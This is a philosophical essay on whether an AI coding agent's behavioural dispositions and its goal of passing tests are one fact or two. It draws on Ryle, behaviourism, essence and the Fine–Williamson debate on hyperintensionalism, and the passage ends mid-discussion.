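# Whether behavioural dispositions are the same fact as having a goal

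## Goals, dispositions and the question

In the philosophy of mind, a goal is a state directed at an outcome, such as wanting to stay dry or intending to win a chess match. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances. The two usually occur together. A person who wants to stay dry, for example, tends to take an umbrella when the sky looks dark and to wait under an awning when it rains. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether wanting to stay dry is anything more than tending to behave in such ways. The same question now arises for language models, because people can observe what these systems do and want to know what goals, if any, they have.

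Take a coding agent, M. It is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that it can read a project's files, edit them, execute commands and receive the results. Suppose that in every circumstance it could meet, M acts so as to make the project's tests pass. If a test fails because of a bug, M fixes the bug. If a library is missing, M installs it. If an error message points to the wrong file, M edits the wrong file, runs the tests again and goes on from the new error. Call this whole pattern D, and call M's having the goal that the tests pass G. Are D and G one fact or two? (A fact here is something that is the case, as opposed to a sentence that reports it, so one fact can have two descriptions.)

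In everyday English, "so as to" implies that M has a purpose, and if D included that purpose, the answer would be trivial. D is therefore only the fact that, in each circumstance, M produces edits, commands and messages that would tend to lead to passing tests if the information it had received were correct. No real agent is this consistent, but the idealisation means that anyone who concludes that M has D but lacks G cannot attribute the difference to lapses in M's behaviour.

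### Dispositions and profiles

The standard example of a disposition is the fragility of a glass. A glass is fragile even if nothing ever strikes it, because a disposition depends on how an object would respond. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) makes the general point that an object need never have behaved in any particular way to have the dispositions it has.

That suggests a definition on which an object is disposed to respond in way R in circumstance C if and only if it would respond in way R if C came about. This is nearly right, but it has well-known counterexamples. In one, a dead wire is attached to a device that senses an approaching conductor and makes the wire live just in time. The wire would conduct electricity if a conductor touched it, yet while dead it seems to lack the disposition to do so. In the opposite kind of case, a fragile glass in a well-packed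 box would survive a blow, though most people would still call it fragile. Some philosophers reply that the packed glass has only the disposition to break when struck without packing, and the dispute continues. Similarly, if an operator installed a program that halted M whenever a test failed, M would repair nothing, but it would be odd to say that M had lost its tendency to repair things.

Many philosophers add that a disposition has a causal basis. Schlosser, in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, describes this basis as an intrinsic property that interacts with the circumstance to produce the response, as the molecular structure of the glass does when something hits it. The basis of M's dispositions presumably lies in the model's numerical weights and the program around it.

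A system's behavioural profile is the set of all its dispositions to outward behaviour, in every circumstance it could meet. D is M's profile. No log of M's runs contains D, because any log, however long, covers only finitely many circumstances. A second agent could match M command for command in ten thousand runs and still have a different profile if, unlike M, it would give up at the first failing test in some programming language that neither has yet encountered.

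The gap between record and profile is especially wide for language models, because the circumstance includes all the text in the model's context. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes language models' beliefs as far more dependent on context than those of people or animals. Changing the context easily changes them, and a model may treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part in it. D covers M's response to every text it could be given, including the many that nobody will ever write.

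### Goals and the beliefs that go with them

Philosophers often distinguish goals from beliefs by their direction of fit, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains. A belief ought to fit the world and is false if it does not, whereas if a desire does not match the world, the world has to change. M's information that nine tests fail is belief-like. M's goal, if it has one, is that no tests fail.

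Goals do not produce behaviour on their own. A person who wants to stay dry will carry an umbrella only if she also believes that it may rain, thinks that an umbrella would help and remembers where she left it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a general form for explaining behaviour this way. If someone wants a result, believes that it will not come about unless some condition holds, and believes that she can bring that condition about, then, other things being equal, she tries to do so. In his example, a man wants rain, believes that it will not rain unless he washes his car, and so washes his car. The belief is silly, but the behaviour makes sense given the belief. M's edit to the wrong file likewise makes sense given the misleading error message.

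Robert Stalnaker defines desire and belief in terms of each other, in a passage quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025). To desire an outcome is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to produce it if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. Whether desire is a disposition is the matter at issue, so a more neutral definition is a better starting point. A goal is a state directed at an outcome which, together with the system's beliefs, makes sense of what the system does. "Goal" here covers both desires and intentions, except where an author separates them.

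### Where the question comes from

Gilbert Ryle largely gave the question its modern form. In *Descartes' myth*, the opening chapter of *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) described what he called the official doctrine about minds, which he traced chiefly to Descartes. According to this doctrine, a person lives through two histories, one of bodily events that anyone can witness and one of mental events that only that person can witness. Onlookers can only infer the mental events from the person's movements, by analogy with their own case, and can never check the inference.

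Ryle called this "the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine" and argued that it rests on a category mistake. His example is a visitor to Oxford who has seen the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the University is. The University is the way everything he has already seen is organised, not a further building. On this view, someone who knew all of D and then looked for M's goal would repeat the visitor's mistake. Ryle accepted that ascribing a mental state to people goes beyond what they have so far said and done. But in a passage that Alston (1971) quotes in *Dispositions and Occurrences*, Ryle denied that it means looking behind their words and actions for hidden causes. He held that the ascription concerns "the powers and propensities of which their actions are exercises".

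The logical behaviourists, including Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel, reached a similar view from a theory of meaning. They held that an empirical statement has meaning only if observation can verify it. Since we can observe other people's minds only through their behaviour, they concluded that statements about minds must be statements about behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, Hempel claimed that every meaningful psychological statement can be translated into one that contains no psychological concepts. A first attempt might say that a person believes that p if and only if she would assert that p if someone asked her. The project failed, mainly because the translations kept needing more mental terms, and Carnap and Hempel abandoned it.

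Scholars dispute whether Ryle belongs in this group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* argues that he offered no programme for translating statements about the mind into statements about behaviour. In his account, an open-ended list of things that Jones might infer, imagine, say or do would support the statement that Jones believes the earth is round. The list includes more than outward behaviour, since a person can imagine something while sitting still.

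Schlosser separates two behaviourist claims. The first is that the meaning of mental words is a matter of behaviour and dispositions. The second is that being in a mental state consists in having those dispositions and acting on them. Behaviourists expected the second claim to follow from the first, but Alston denied that it does. Suppose that the concept of a skill is purely dispositional, so that calling someone skilled only says how she would perform. The state that makes the description true may still involve something going on inside her that the concept leaves out. If that is right, even a perfect analysis of the word "goal" would not settle what sort of state M is in when the word applies to it.

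### The possible answers

Almost everyone accepts that behaviour is evidence of what a person wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that the step from there to the claim that mentality consists in behaviour is short and in some ways appealing. There are places to stop along the way, however, and for M they give four possible answers:

- D is evidence for G and nothing more.
- D and G always go together, as a matter of fact or by a law of nature.
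- D and G go together necessarily, so that no possible system has one without the other.
- D and G are the same fact.

The last answer is stronger than the one before it, since two facts might be inseparable and still be two.

The choice matters to anyone who wants to infer M's goals from its behaviour. Suppose a team of engineers has established that M has exactly the profile D. If D is only evidence, the team has good grounds for ascribing G but could still be wrong, and it would be sensible to look inside M for something that settles the matter. If a law of nature connects D and G, the team has to know that the law applies to M, since a regularity that holds for people and dogs may not hold for a system with so different an origin. If the connection is necessary, nothing found inside M could show that it lacks G, and the only remaining worry is the practical one that the team has seen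 a limited number of runs. The same is true if D and G are the same fact, but then the team also has no further fact to look for, and cannot ask whether M behaves as it does because of its goal, as though these were two things.

Current research on language models tends to treat internal states and behaviour separately. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, distinguishes between a model's behaviour, its internal representations and its mechanisms. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) examines internal representations and dispositions to act separately, and concludes that language models have robust internal representations but that the evidence on robust dispositions to act is inconclusive. If a goal is just a behavioural profile, only the finding about dispositions bears directly on whether a model has goals, whereas both findings are relevant if a goal is an inner state.

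### Three theories of what a goal is

Dispositionalism is the view that having an attitude, such as a belief or desire, consists in having a certain pattern of dispositions. A dispositionalist who counts only dispositions to outward behaviour can say that G consists in a pattern within D, namely that M's responses to what it is told all tend towards passing tests.

Interpretationism, also called interpretivism, is the view that a system has an attitude if and only if ascribing the attitude explains or predicts its behaviour well. Its best-known defenders are Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. An interpretationist would ask whether ascribing to M the goal that the tests pass explains or predicts its behaviour well across many different projects.

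Representationalism is the view that to have an attitude is to have an inner representation that plays a certain causal role. In Fodor's version, M has the goal only if it contains a representation that means that the tests pass and that plays the causal role of a desire.

Sometimes all three theories give the same result. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss simulated characters, each of which combines a language model with a written memory. One character's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and the character invited every resident of the simulated town, asked what activities they would like and worked the replies into its plans. Dispositionalists and interpretationists can point to this pattern of behaviour as evidence of the goal. Representationalists can point to a sentence in a text file that states the goal and helps to cause the behaviour. But this case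 is easy because the designers wrote the goal down. The description of M specifies D but not M's internal workings, so a representationalist cannot yet say whether M has G.

The name of a theory also doesn't show which of the four answers its holder would give. Eric Schwitzgebel is a dispositionalist who counts dispositions to think and feel as well as dispositions to act, so for him D, which covers only outward behaviour, is at most part of what fully having a goal would involve. The wording of a theory matters too. Stalnaker wrote that to desire something *is* to be disposed in a certain way, whereas Ruth Barcan Marcus wrote that a person believes something *just in case* she is disposed to act as if it were so. Among interpretationists, William Child distinguishes those who think that being open to a certain interpretation constitutes having a belief from those who claim only that a thing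 has the belief just in case it is open to that interpretation. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini adopt the weaker claim, which is enough for their question of whether artificial systems have beliefs at all, but would not be enough to show that G is nothing besides D.

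## Necessary and sufficient conditions, and identity of facts

Ruth Barcan Marcus's phrase "just in case" means "if and only if". A claim of the form "A if and only if B" is called a biconditional, and it combines two simpler claims. D is a sufficient condition for G if M has G whenever it has D, and a necessary condition if M has G only when it has D. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of Cockneys, who by the traditional definition are all and only the people born within the sound of Bow Bells. Being born there is therefore both necessary and sufficient for being a Cockney. Often only one of the two claims holds. Air is necessary for human life (Swartz 1997, *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions*), but a person with plenty of air can still starve.

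A biconditional can be true without being necessarily true. So someone who grants that a system has goal G if and only if it has dispositions D has not yet said whether this could have been false.

### Four grades

The weakest kind of biconditional happens to be true but could have been false. A stock example is that a creature has a heart if and only if it has kidneys, which is only roughly true but which philosophers grant for the sake of the example. Guigon (2015), in *Coextension and Identity*, points out that a creature with a heart and no kidneys is logically possible. If D and G were related in this way, every existing system would have both or neither, but someone could have built a system with D alone.

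Other biconditionals hold by natural law. In a sealed, rigid container, the pressure of a gas rises if and only if its temperature rises. An engineer can rely on this even for containers that nobody has yet made. But most philosophers think that the laws of nature could have been different, and under other laws a gas might have become hotter without its pressure rising. D and G would be related in this way if, for example, goals were inner states and the actual laws allowed no system to behave so consistently without one.

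Some biconditionals hold in every possible circumstance, whatever the laws of nature. For example, a triangular figure has three angles and a trilateral figure has three sides. Guigon notes that every possible triangular figure is trilateral, and vice versa. Philosophers call this metaphysical necessity, and two facts linked by such a biconditional are necessarily equivalent.

The strongest relation between conditions is identity. *To Be F Is To Be G* (Dorr 2016) gives the example that to be a vixen is to be a female fox. This is a single condition that English can express with either a word or a phrase, so it is misleading to speak of two conditions that always occur together.

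### Identities that people had to discover

How strong a biconditional is does not depend on whether people establish it by reflection or by observation. Dorr's examples of identities include the definition of a continuous function in terms of open sets, which mathematicians can work out on paper, and the claim that being a hydrogen atom is being an atom with a single proton in its nucleus, which took experiments to establish. Correia and Skiles, in *Grounding, Essence, and Identity*, give the example that for the Atlantic to be full of water is for it to be full of H2O molecules, which nobody could have found out by thinking about the word "water".

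"Water" and "H2O" applied to the same stuff in virtue of the same property even when the two expressions differed in meaning. Guigon observes that, before the discovery that water is H2O, it was part of the meaning of "water", but not of "H2O", that water quenches thirst. Guigon cites David Armstrong, who believed that properties are real but sharply distinguished the meaning of a word from the property in virtue of which it applies.

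This makes the failure of the logical behaviourists' translations weaker evidence against the identity, because that failure is a result about meaning. M's having G might still be the same fact as its having D, even though "goal" does not mean "behavioural profile". But chemists had evidence that water is H2O, and anyone who identifies G with D also needs a reason. It is not obvious what experiment on M's behaviour could supply one, since M behaves the same way whether G and D are one fact or two.

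Being able to prove by reflection alone that two properties always occur together does not guarantee that they are identical either. Anyone can prove that triangular figures are trilateral, but philosophers still disagree about whether being triangular and being trilateral are the same property.

### One fact with two descriptions

Dorr's phrase "to be F is to be G" suits general conditions such as being a vixen. For particular facts, Correia and Skiles use whole sentences and say that for p to be the case is for q to be the case. The identity claim about M is then that for M to have G is for M to have D. This does not imply that M has either of them, just as a definition of "bachelor" does not imply that there are any bachelors.

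Rayo, in *Absolute Generality Reconsidered*, explains "just is" as "there is no difference between". For example, Susan's being a sibling just is her sharing a parent with someone. Rayo says that when God made it the case that Susan shared a parent, there was nothing extra to do to make her a sibling. If Susan is a sibling, then "Susan is a sibling" and "Susan shares a parent" are both full and accurate descriptions of the same feature of reality.

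English sentences of the form "to X is to Y" can state an identity, but they also have other uses that are easy to confuse with it. "To be a teacher is to be forever an optimist" is a remark about what teaching is like. "To be red is to be coloured" is true in a sense, but only in one direction, since many coloured things are not red. Someone who says that to want a thing is to be disposed to pursue it may likewise mean only that the disposition comes with the wanting, or is part of it.

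In *Essence, Modality, and Identity*, Correia and Skiles define being A as part of what it is to be B if there is some further condition C such that to be B is to be both A and C. For example, part of what it is for someone to know a proposition is for the proposition to be true. Eric Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism similarly treats D as at most part of fully having a goal. If D is only part of what it is to have G, anything that has G must have D, but a system could have D and lack the rest. Engineers who have observed D therefore cannot deduce from it that the system has G.

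Identity in the full sense is symmetric, so if for M to have G is for M to have D, then for M to have D is for M to have G. An identity claim therefore makes neither behaviour nor goals more basic than the other. Whether one fact holds in virtue of the other is a separate question, about what philosophers call grounding. Dorr once rejected this symmetry of identity but now thinks it obvious. He suggests that "To be a female fox is to be a vixen" sounds odd only because it doesn't help someone who asks what a female fox is.

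"One fact or two?" is best taken as a convenient way of asking whether for M to have G is for M to have D. The question doesn't require facts to be things that people could count as they count planets. Correia and Skiles disagree with each other about whether facts are things, and they frame their theory so that it does not depend on the answer. Dorr is similarly cautious about properties. To be a non-self-instantiator is to fail to instantiate oneself, but a property of failing to instantiate oneself would instantiate itself if and only if it did not.

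Dorr lists five marks of the kind of claim he has in mind:

- Stressing the "is", or writing "just is", brings out the intended sense.
- "To be F is to be G" means the same as "being F and being G are one and the same".
- The claim is necessary if it is true and impossible if it is false.
- It entails that, necessarily, all and only F things are G.
- It gives a very satisfying explanation of why, necessarily, all and only F things are G, and leaves nothing more to be puzzled about.

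The last mark is the most useful one for telling identity from necessary equivalence. Hesperus and Phosphorus are old names for the evening star and the morning star, both of which turned out to be the planet Venus. An astronomer can explain how people found this out, but it is hard to know what would count as an answer to the question of *why* Hesperus is Phosphorus. By contrast, it makes sense to ask why a figure with three angles must have three sides. Two sides meet at each corner and each side has two ends, so there are as many corners as sides. If G and D were necessarily equivalent but distinct, someone could likewise ask why no possible system could have one without the other. Anyone who holds that they are distinct would have to give an answer or say that there is none.

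Rayo thinks this is at least a benefit of accepting the identity. In a passage that Dorr discusses in a review of Rayo's *The Construction of Logical Space*, Rayo considers the claim that to experience the sensation of seeing red just is to be in a certain brain state. Someone who accepts this claim no longer has to explain why people in that brain state see red and not some other colour, but she can no longer appeal to possible cases in which a person is in the brain state without the sensation. Similarly, someone who identifies G with D does not have to explain why anything that behaves like M has a goal, but can no longer appeal to possible cases in which a system has D and lacks G.

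Dorr doubts that avoiding a question is much of a reason to accept an identity, because accepting any sentence lets us avoid the questions that presuppose its denial. He imagines a physicist who is asked why there are fewer families of particles than dimensions of spacetime, and who replies that for this to be so just is for three to be less than four. The reply would end the inquiry, but it is absurd. The analogy seems right, so an identity between G and D needs support beyond the fact that accepting it would leave nothing to explain.

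### From identity to necessity

If G and D are one fact, they are necessarily equivalent. The proof takes three lines, in which □ stands for "necessarily", ↔ for "if and only if" and ≡ for identity of facts:

1. Necessarily, M has D if and only if M has D. □(D ↔ D)
2. For M to have G is for M to have D. G ≡ D
3. Therefore, necessarily, M has G if and only if M has D. □(G ↔ D)

Line 1 is a truth of logic, and line 2 is the assumption that G and D are the same fact. Line 3 replaces the first D in line 1 with G. Leibniz's law, the principle that identical things share all their features, permits this replacement. Under the assumption, whatever is true of D is also true of G, including that it necessarily goes with D.

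Correia and Skiles give a general version of this argument in reply to Jessica Leech, who had argued that they could not explain without circularity why identities of this kind entail necessity. They answer that, besides the identity itself, the argument needs only something like line 1, which people can accept whatever they think necessity is. The same method yields a stronger result, by a proof that Marcus and Saul Kripke first gave for identity between objects. Necessarily, for M to have D is for M to have D. So if for M to have G is for M to have D, that too is necessary.

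Anyone who wants to resist the proof has to deny that Leibniz's law applies to statements about what is necessary or possible. Bacon and Russell (2017), in *The Logic of Opacity*, mention a puzzle that might tempt someone to deny this. Some philosophers hold that a statue just is the clay it consists of, yet it seems that the clay could survive being squashed and the statue could not. One response is that what is possible for a thing depends on how people describe it. But to apply that response here, someone would have to say that G and D are one fact even though a system could have D without G, and it is then unclear what calling them one fact means. Dorr, and Correia and Skiles, all let Leibniz's law apply to metaphysical necessity, and this seems the better choice for the question about M.

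The reverse step, from necessary equivalence to identity, does not follow in the same way. Suppose that □(G ↔ D). Trivially, for M to have D is for M to have D. To conclude that for M to have G is for M to have D, we must replace the first D with G, and Leibniz's law allows this only if G and D are already known to be identical. The step therefore needs a further premise, intensionalism, on which necessarily equivalent facts are always the same fact. Rayo accepts intensionalism, while Correia and Skiles reject it.

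Rayo's picture of God at work doesn't show whether conditions that are necessary and sufficient for each other are the same fact. When God draws a figure with three angles, God doesn't have to do anything more to give it three sides, and this is true whether having three angles and having three sides are one fact or two. Similarly, if M's developers only had to produce D to give M the goal, that would show at most that D is sufficient for G.

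### Leibniz's law and the masked man

Leibniz's law also provides a test for non-identity. If G has a feature that D lacks, they are two facts. By this test, having a heart differs from having kidneys, because having a heart is necessary for having a heart and having kidneys is not, since a creature could have a heart without kidneys. Nominalists deny that properties exist in addition to the things that have them. Guigon defends a way for some nominalists to resist arguments of this kind, though he grants that common sense is against them. For M, a single possible system with D but without G would show that having the goal is not the same as having the dispositions.

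We must apply the law carefully when the supposed feature concerns what somebody knows or believes. The ancient Greek logician Eubulides posed the problem with a hooded man, who often wears a mask in modern versions. You know who your father is but not who the masked man is, so it seems to follow that the masked man is not your father. Yet he might be. Priest (2002), in *The Hooded Man*, treats the puzzle as a case where the rule that lets people replace one name of a thing with another appears to fail for knowledge.

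Oberlin College's *Some Arguments for Dualism* gives an arithmetical example. Susy knows that 2 + 2 = 4 but, not having done the division, does not know that 493827156 divided by 123456789 is also 4. It does not follow that the sum and the quotient are different numbers.

Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong. Bacon and Russell discuss Asher, who believes that Hesperus is bright and does not believe that Phosphorus is bright, and they describe several responses:

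- "Believes" depends on context, and its meaning shifts between the two reports.
- A name inside a belief report refers to a way of thinking about the planet and not to the planet itself, as Gottlob Frege held.
- Asher's believing that Hesperus is bright does not entail that Hesperus is such that Asher believes it to be bright.
- The reports are true as they stand, and exchanging names for the same thing can turn a truth about belief into a falsehood.

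Bacon and Russell explore the last of these responses and still find a way to hold that there is no property the planet both has and lacks. The arguments about Asher and Susy fail on every response, so we can see without settling the dispute that what a person knows or believes is not a test of identity.

The engineers can know that M has D without knowing whether it has G, even if G and D are the same fact. People knew for centuries that their glasses contained water without knowing that they contained H2O. It would therefore be a fallacy for the engineers to infer that G is something over and above D because they know about D and not about G. To show that G and D are distinct, they would need a premise about M or about other possible systems.

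The same problem arises within descriptions of what someone wants. Dorr notes that someone can apparently want a square garden without wanting a rectangular and equilateral one, even though to be square is to be rectangular and equilateral. Similarly, suppose that in M's project, the tests' passing is the same fact as a certain program's returning zero. It would not follow without further argument that if M wants the tests to pass, M wants the program to return zero. This concerns which descriptions of an outcome correctly report M's goal, and does not show that M's having the goal is a different fact from M's having certain dispositions.

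### One model and every possible system

The identity in line 2 of the proof is about M alone. Correia and Skiles call such claims factual identities and distinguish them from generic ones, such as the claim that to be a bachelor is to be an unmarried adult male. The generic claim about goals would be that for any system to have the goal that the tests pass is for it to have M's pattern of dispositions.

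At the weakest grade, a biconditional about M alone carries almost no information. "M has G if and only if M has D" is true whenever M has both or neither, even by coincidence. If M has G, it is also true that M has G if and only if Paris is in France. A merely factual biconditional is interesting only when it covers many systems.

We can naturally infer a particular identity from a generic one. If to be a vixen is to be a female fox, then for Nelly to be a vixen is for Nelly to be a female fox. Dorr (2014), in *How Fine-grained is Reality?*, uses an assumption about substitution to derive a principle that allows this inference, though he points out that a slightly different assumption does not yield the principle. The reverse inference is invalid. For Bob to be someone whom Bob admires is for Bob to admire himself, but for Alice to be someone whom Bob admires is not for Alice to admire herself.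 So even if G and D are one fact in M, it does not follow that having the goal and having the dispositions are the same in people or in another model.

The generic claim could also be false in more ways. A person may want the tests to pass and still go home at six with half of them failing, whereas M, by stipulation, never stops. A biconditional about every possible system would therefore need a looser pattern than D, one that allows for fatigue and for other things the system wants. The engineers don't need to find that pattern, because they need only the claim that D is sufficient for G.

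However, the engineers do need the connection between behaviour and G to be general. They can observe M's behaviour, but they have no independent way to detect G, so they cannot check the connection in M alone. They have to infer it from a claim about a class of systems that includes M. If that claim is only a regularity among people and animals, it may not extend to M. If it covers every possible system, M cannot be an exception, but a survey of actual systems is not enough to establish it, so the engineers will have to rely on philosophical argument.

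A true biconditional of any grade that covers M entails that if M has D, it has G. The grades differ in what they entail about how M could have been and in how much they leave unexplained. In the table, each grade is a claim about all systems, and D stands for whatever pattern the correct version would mention.

| Grade of "G if and only if D" | Could M have had D without G? | If different training had left M without D, would M have lacked G? | What is left to explain about the link |
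|---|---|---|---|
| True as things happen to be (hearts and kidneys) | The claim leaves this open, even under the actual laws of nature | Not necessarily | Whether there is any link beyond coincidence |
| True by natural law (pressure and temperature) | Only if the laws of nature had been different | Yes, under the actual laws | Why the law holds |
| True in every possible circumstance (triangular and trilateral) | No | Yes | Why no possible system has one without the other, unless G and D are also identical |
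| Identity (vixen and female fox) | No | Yes, because lacking D would be lacking G | Nothing |

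## Whether facts that always go together can be different facts

If no possible system could have G without D, or D without G, it is hard to see what a difference between them would consist in. Intensionalists think that there could be no difference, and their view supplies the premise that leads from a necessary biconditional to an identity:

1. Necessarily, M has G if and only if M has D. □(G ↔ D)
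2. If M necessarily has G if and only if it has D, then for M to have G is for M to have D. □(G ↔ D) → (G ≡ D)
3. Therefore, for M to have G is for M to have D. G ≡ D

Line 2 applies intensionalism to M. Intensionalists hold that necessarily equivalent facts are the same fact, so for them establishing line 1 settles the question. Hyperintensionalists, who hold that such facts can be distinct, would want some further reason to accept line 2. Line 1 is a claim about what systems are possible, and intensionalism does not help to establish it.

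The necessity in line 1 is metaphysical, since a link that holds only by natural law, like the one between pressure and temperature, does not suggest that the two are identical. In *A Debate on Hyperintensionalism* (Fine and Williamson 2026), Kit Fine defends hyperintensionalism and Timothy Williamson defends intensionalism. Fine points out that intensionalism is always relative to some kind of necessity.

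### Facts as divisions among possibilities

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis start from the idea that a description divides possible worlds, or ways things could be, into those that fit it and those that do not. Someone who learns that nine tests fail can rule out every world in which a different number fail. On the simplest version of this theory, a sentence expresses the set of worlds in which it is true. Sets with the same members are the same set, so if "M has G" and "M has D" are true in the same worlds, they express the same thing.

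The framework has been very successful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) lists applications in linguistics, game theory, decision theory, economics and artificial intelligence. In the debate with Fine, Williamson adds that probability theory uses essentially the same mathematical structure, with "outcomes" in place of worlds and "events" in place of propositions.

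Treating propositions as identical when they are true in the same possible worlds has an awkward consequence for knowledge. If mathematical truths are true in every possible world, they all express the same proposition, so anyone who knows that 2 + 2 = 4 should also know Fermat's Last Theorem. Stalnaker replied that people who seem not to know a necessary truth actually don't know which proposition a sentence expresses. But a mathematician can understand the sentence "every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes" and still wonder whether it is true. Lewis suggested that a person's beliefs are divided into separate fragments, each consistent, which she may fail to combine. This explains people who contradict themselves better than it explains people who have all the premises in mind but cannot find the proof.

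These are serious problems for a theory of belief. They count for less against intensionalism about facts, because differences in what people know or believe do not reliably show that there are two facts. Lewis also did not think that possible worlds ruled out every finer distinction. He suggested that treating properties as structured might distinguish being triangular from being trilateral.

### Socrates and the set whose only member is Socrates

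Hyperintensionalists need a pair of facts that go together in every possible world but differ in some way that does not depend on what anybody knows. The most influential example comes from Fine's paper *Essence and Modality* (1994). It concerns Socrates and {Socrates}, the set whose only member is Socrates:

1. Necessarily, Socrates is Socrates if and only if he belongs to {Socrates}.
2. It is essential to Socrates that he is Socrates.
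3. It is not essential to Socrates that he belongs to {Socrates}.
4. If these were the same fact, one would be essential to Socrates if and only if the other was.
5. Therefore, they are different facts, although they are necessarily equivalent.

In Fine's sense, what is essential to a thing belongs to its nature. The first claim comes from a widely held view about when sets exist, and the fourth applies Leibniz's law. The controversial claim is that belonging to the set {Socrates} is not essential to Socrates. Fine argues that nothing about a person's nature requires any sets to exist. By contrast, having Socrates as a member does seem essential to {Socrates}, because a set is in some sense built from its members.

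One way to resist Fine's argument is to define essence in terms of necessity. According to Korbmacher (2016), in *Properties Grounded in Identity*, the standard analysis for most of the twentieth century was that a property is essential to a thing if and only if the thing cannot exist without it. By that definition, belonging to {Socrates} is essential to Socrates. But Korbmacher argues that there are at least two concepts of an essential property, this one and Fine's. If Fine's concept picks out a real feature of facts, that is enough for his argument, since two facts that differ in any feature are different facts.

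Williamson raises a more ambitious objection in *Essences, Heuristics, and Metaphysical Illusions*. He argues that we make the same kind of judgement about numbers, where it is provably wrong. We can think of 8 as built up from 7 by adding 1. It then seems essential to 8 that it is 7 + 1, but not that it is 9 – 1, because 9 comes later and seems to have nothing to do with what 8 is. Yet 9 – 1 is 8, and it is trivially essential to 8 that it is 8. If "9 – 1" simply refers to a number, as "8" does, we can replace one with the other without making a true sentence false. It is therefore essential to 8 that it is 9 – 1. This proof uses only the logic of identity and does not assume intensionalism.

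Williamson attributes the mistake to a heuristic, or rule of thumb. When people consider whether something is essential to 8, they ask whether it would help to answer the question "What is 8?", and they reject anything that mentions irrelevant material. Similarly, if a yellow truck knocked John down, we may hesitate to say that he got injured because a yellow truck hit him, since the colour made no difference. The heuristic is quick and often useful, but people who rely on it respond to the parts of a sentence without checking what the whole sentence expresses. They would reject the claim about {Socrates} because it mentions a set, whether or not the claim was true.

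More broadly, Williamson argues that hyperintensional theories overfit. A scientist overfits when she complicates a theory to match every data point, including measurement errors. If judgements about essence are unreliable, a theory that draws extra distinctions to respect all of them has the same fault. But Williamson grants that he has no comparable proof that the judgement about Socrates is false, so his argument weakens Fine's evidence without showing that there is only one fact.

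### Triangular and trilateral

Elliott Sober argued for distinct but necessarily equivalent properties with the example of a device that responds to one of them and not to the other. Suppose that a device feels its way around a straight-sided figure, counts the corners and switches on a light if there are exactly three. Someone gives it a triangle and the light comes on. A simple version of the argument is:

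1. Necessarily, a figure is triangular if and only if it is trilateral.
2. The light comes on because the figure is triangular.
3. It is not because the figure is trilateral that the light comes on.
4. If being triangular and being trilateral were the same property, whatever happened because of one would happen because of the other.
5. Therefore, they are different properties.

This argument has an advantage over the one about Socrates, because the device's result doesn't depend on anyone's judgement about what is relevant. Whether the light comes on depends on the figure and the mechanism, not on how anybody describes them.

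An intensionalist can accept that the device responds to corners, though, and still deny that being triangular and being trilateral are different. Four straight lines joined end to end, with the ends left open, form a zigzag with three corners. The device would light up for the zigzag, whereas one that detected three sides would not. So once open figures are included, having three corners and having three sides are not necessarily equivalent, and intensionalists already count them as different properties.

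Sober's defender can add a component that rejects open figures. A device that counts corners and one that counts sides would then light up for exactly the same figures, though by different mechanisms. But an intensionalist can describe that difference by saying which parts of a figure each mechanism touches and how each counter would respond to a zigzag. The argument then rests only on the judgement that the light comes on because the whole figure is triangular and not because it is trilateral. The intensionalist will say that this judgement depends on which description better explains how the device works.

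### "P" and "P, or P and Q"

Fine's other example compares the sentences "Johnny is having ice cream" and "Johnny is having ice cream, or he is having ice cream and chocolate", which have the forms "P" and "P, or P and Q". They are true in the same possible worlds, because having ice cream and chocolate is one way of having ice cream. Yet Fine holds that the first sentence corresponds to a single fact, Johnny's having ice cream, whereas either that fact or his having ice cream and chocolate could make the second sentence true.

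Suppose a parent tells Johnny that he may have ice cream. "Johnny has ice cream" is necessarily equivalent to "Johnny has ice cream, or ice cream and chocolate." If the two sentences were interchangeable, Johnny could infer that he may have ice cream, or ice cream and chocolate. Permission to do one thing or another normally allows a person to do either, so he could conclude that he may have both ice cream and chocolate. By the same reasoning, he could have anything else too. One explanation of why this reasoning fails is that the sentences have different meanings, even though they are necessarily equivalent.

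Fine rejects intensionalism about reality, but in the debate he grants it for the sake of argument. He uses this example to claim only that a language for describing reality could still distinguish the two sentences. To conclude from the example that there are two facts, we would have to assume that two sentences describe the same fact only if the same things can make them true. An intensionalist has no reason to accept that assumption.

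Williamson also doubts that the idea of making a sentence true works in general. It is plausible for sentences with "or" or "and" and for claims that something exists, such as "There is a pen on the table", but it is much less clear what makes it true that there are no dragons. Fine describes one answer, in which we list everything in the universe, say of each thing that it is not a dragon, and add that these are all the things there are. Williamson recalls that Bertrand Russell rejected an answer of this kind as circular, because "these are all the things there are" is another claim that something does not exist.

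Fine replies that his account is of meaning, not of the ultimate structure of the world, so he doesn't need to be strict about what counts as making a sentence true. This reply protects his theory of language but makes it less useful for showing that there are two facts, because a difference in what makes two sentences true may then be only a difference in meaning.

### Whether the difference lies in our descriptions

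Williamson suspects that hyperintensionalists mistake features of language for features of the world. For example, "Mary is guilty or not guilty" seems to be about Mary, and "John is guilty or not guilty" about John. Both are true in every possible world, so an intensionalist must say they express the same proposition. Williamson explains the apparent difference by arguing that being about someone is a feature of what people say, not of the states of affairs they describe.

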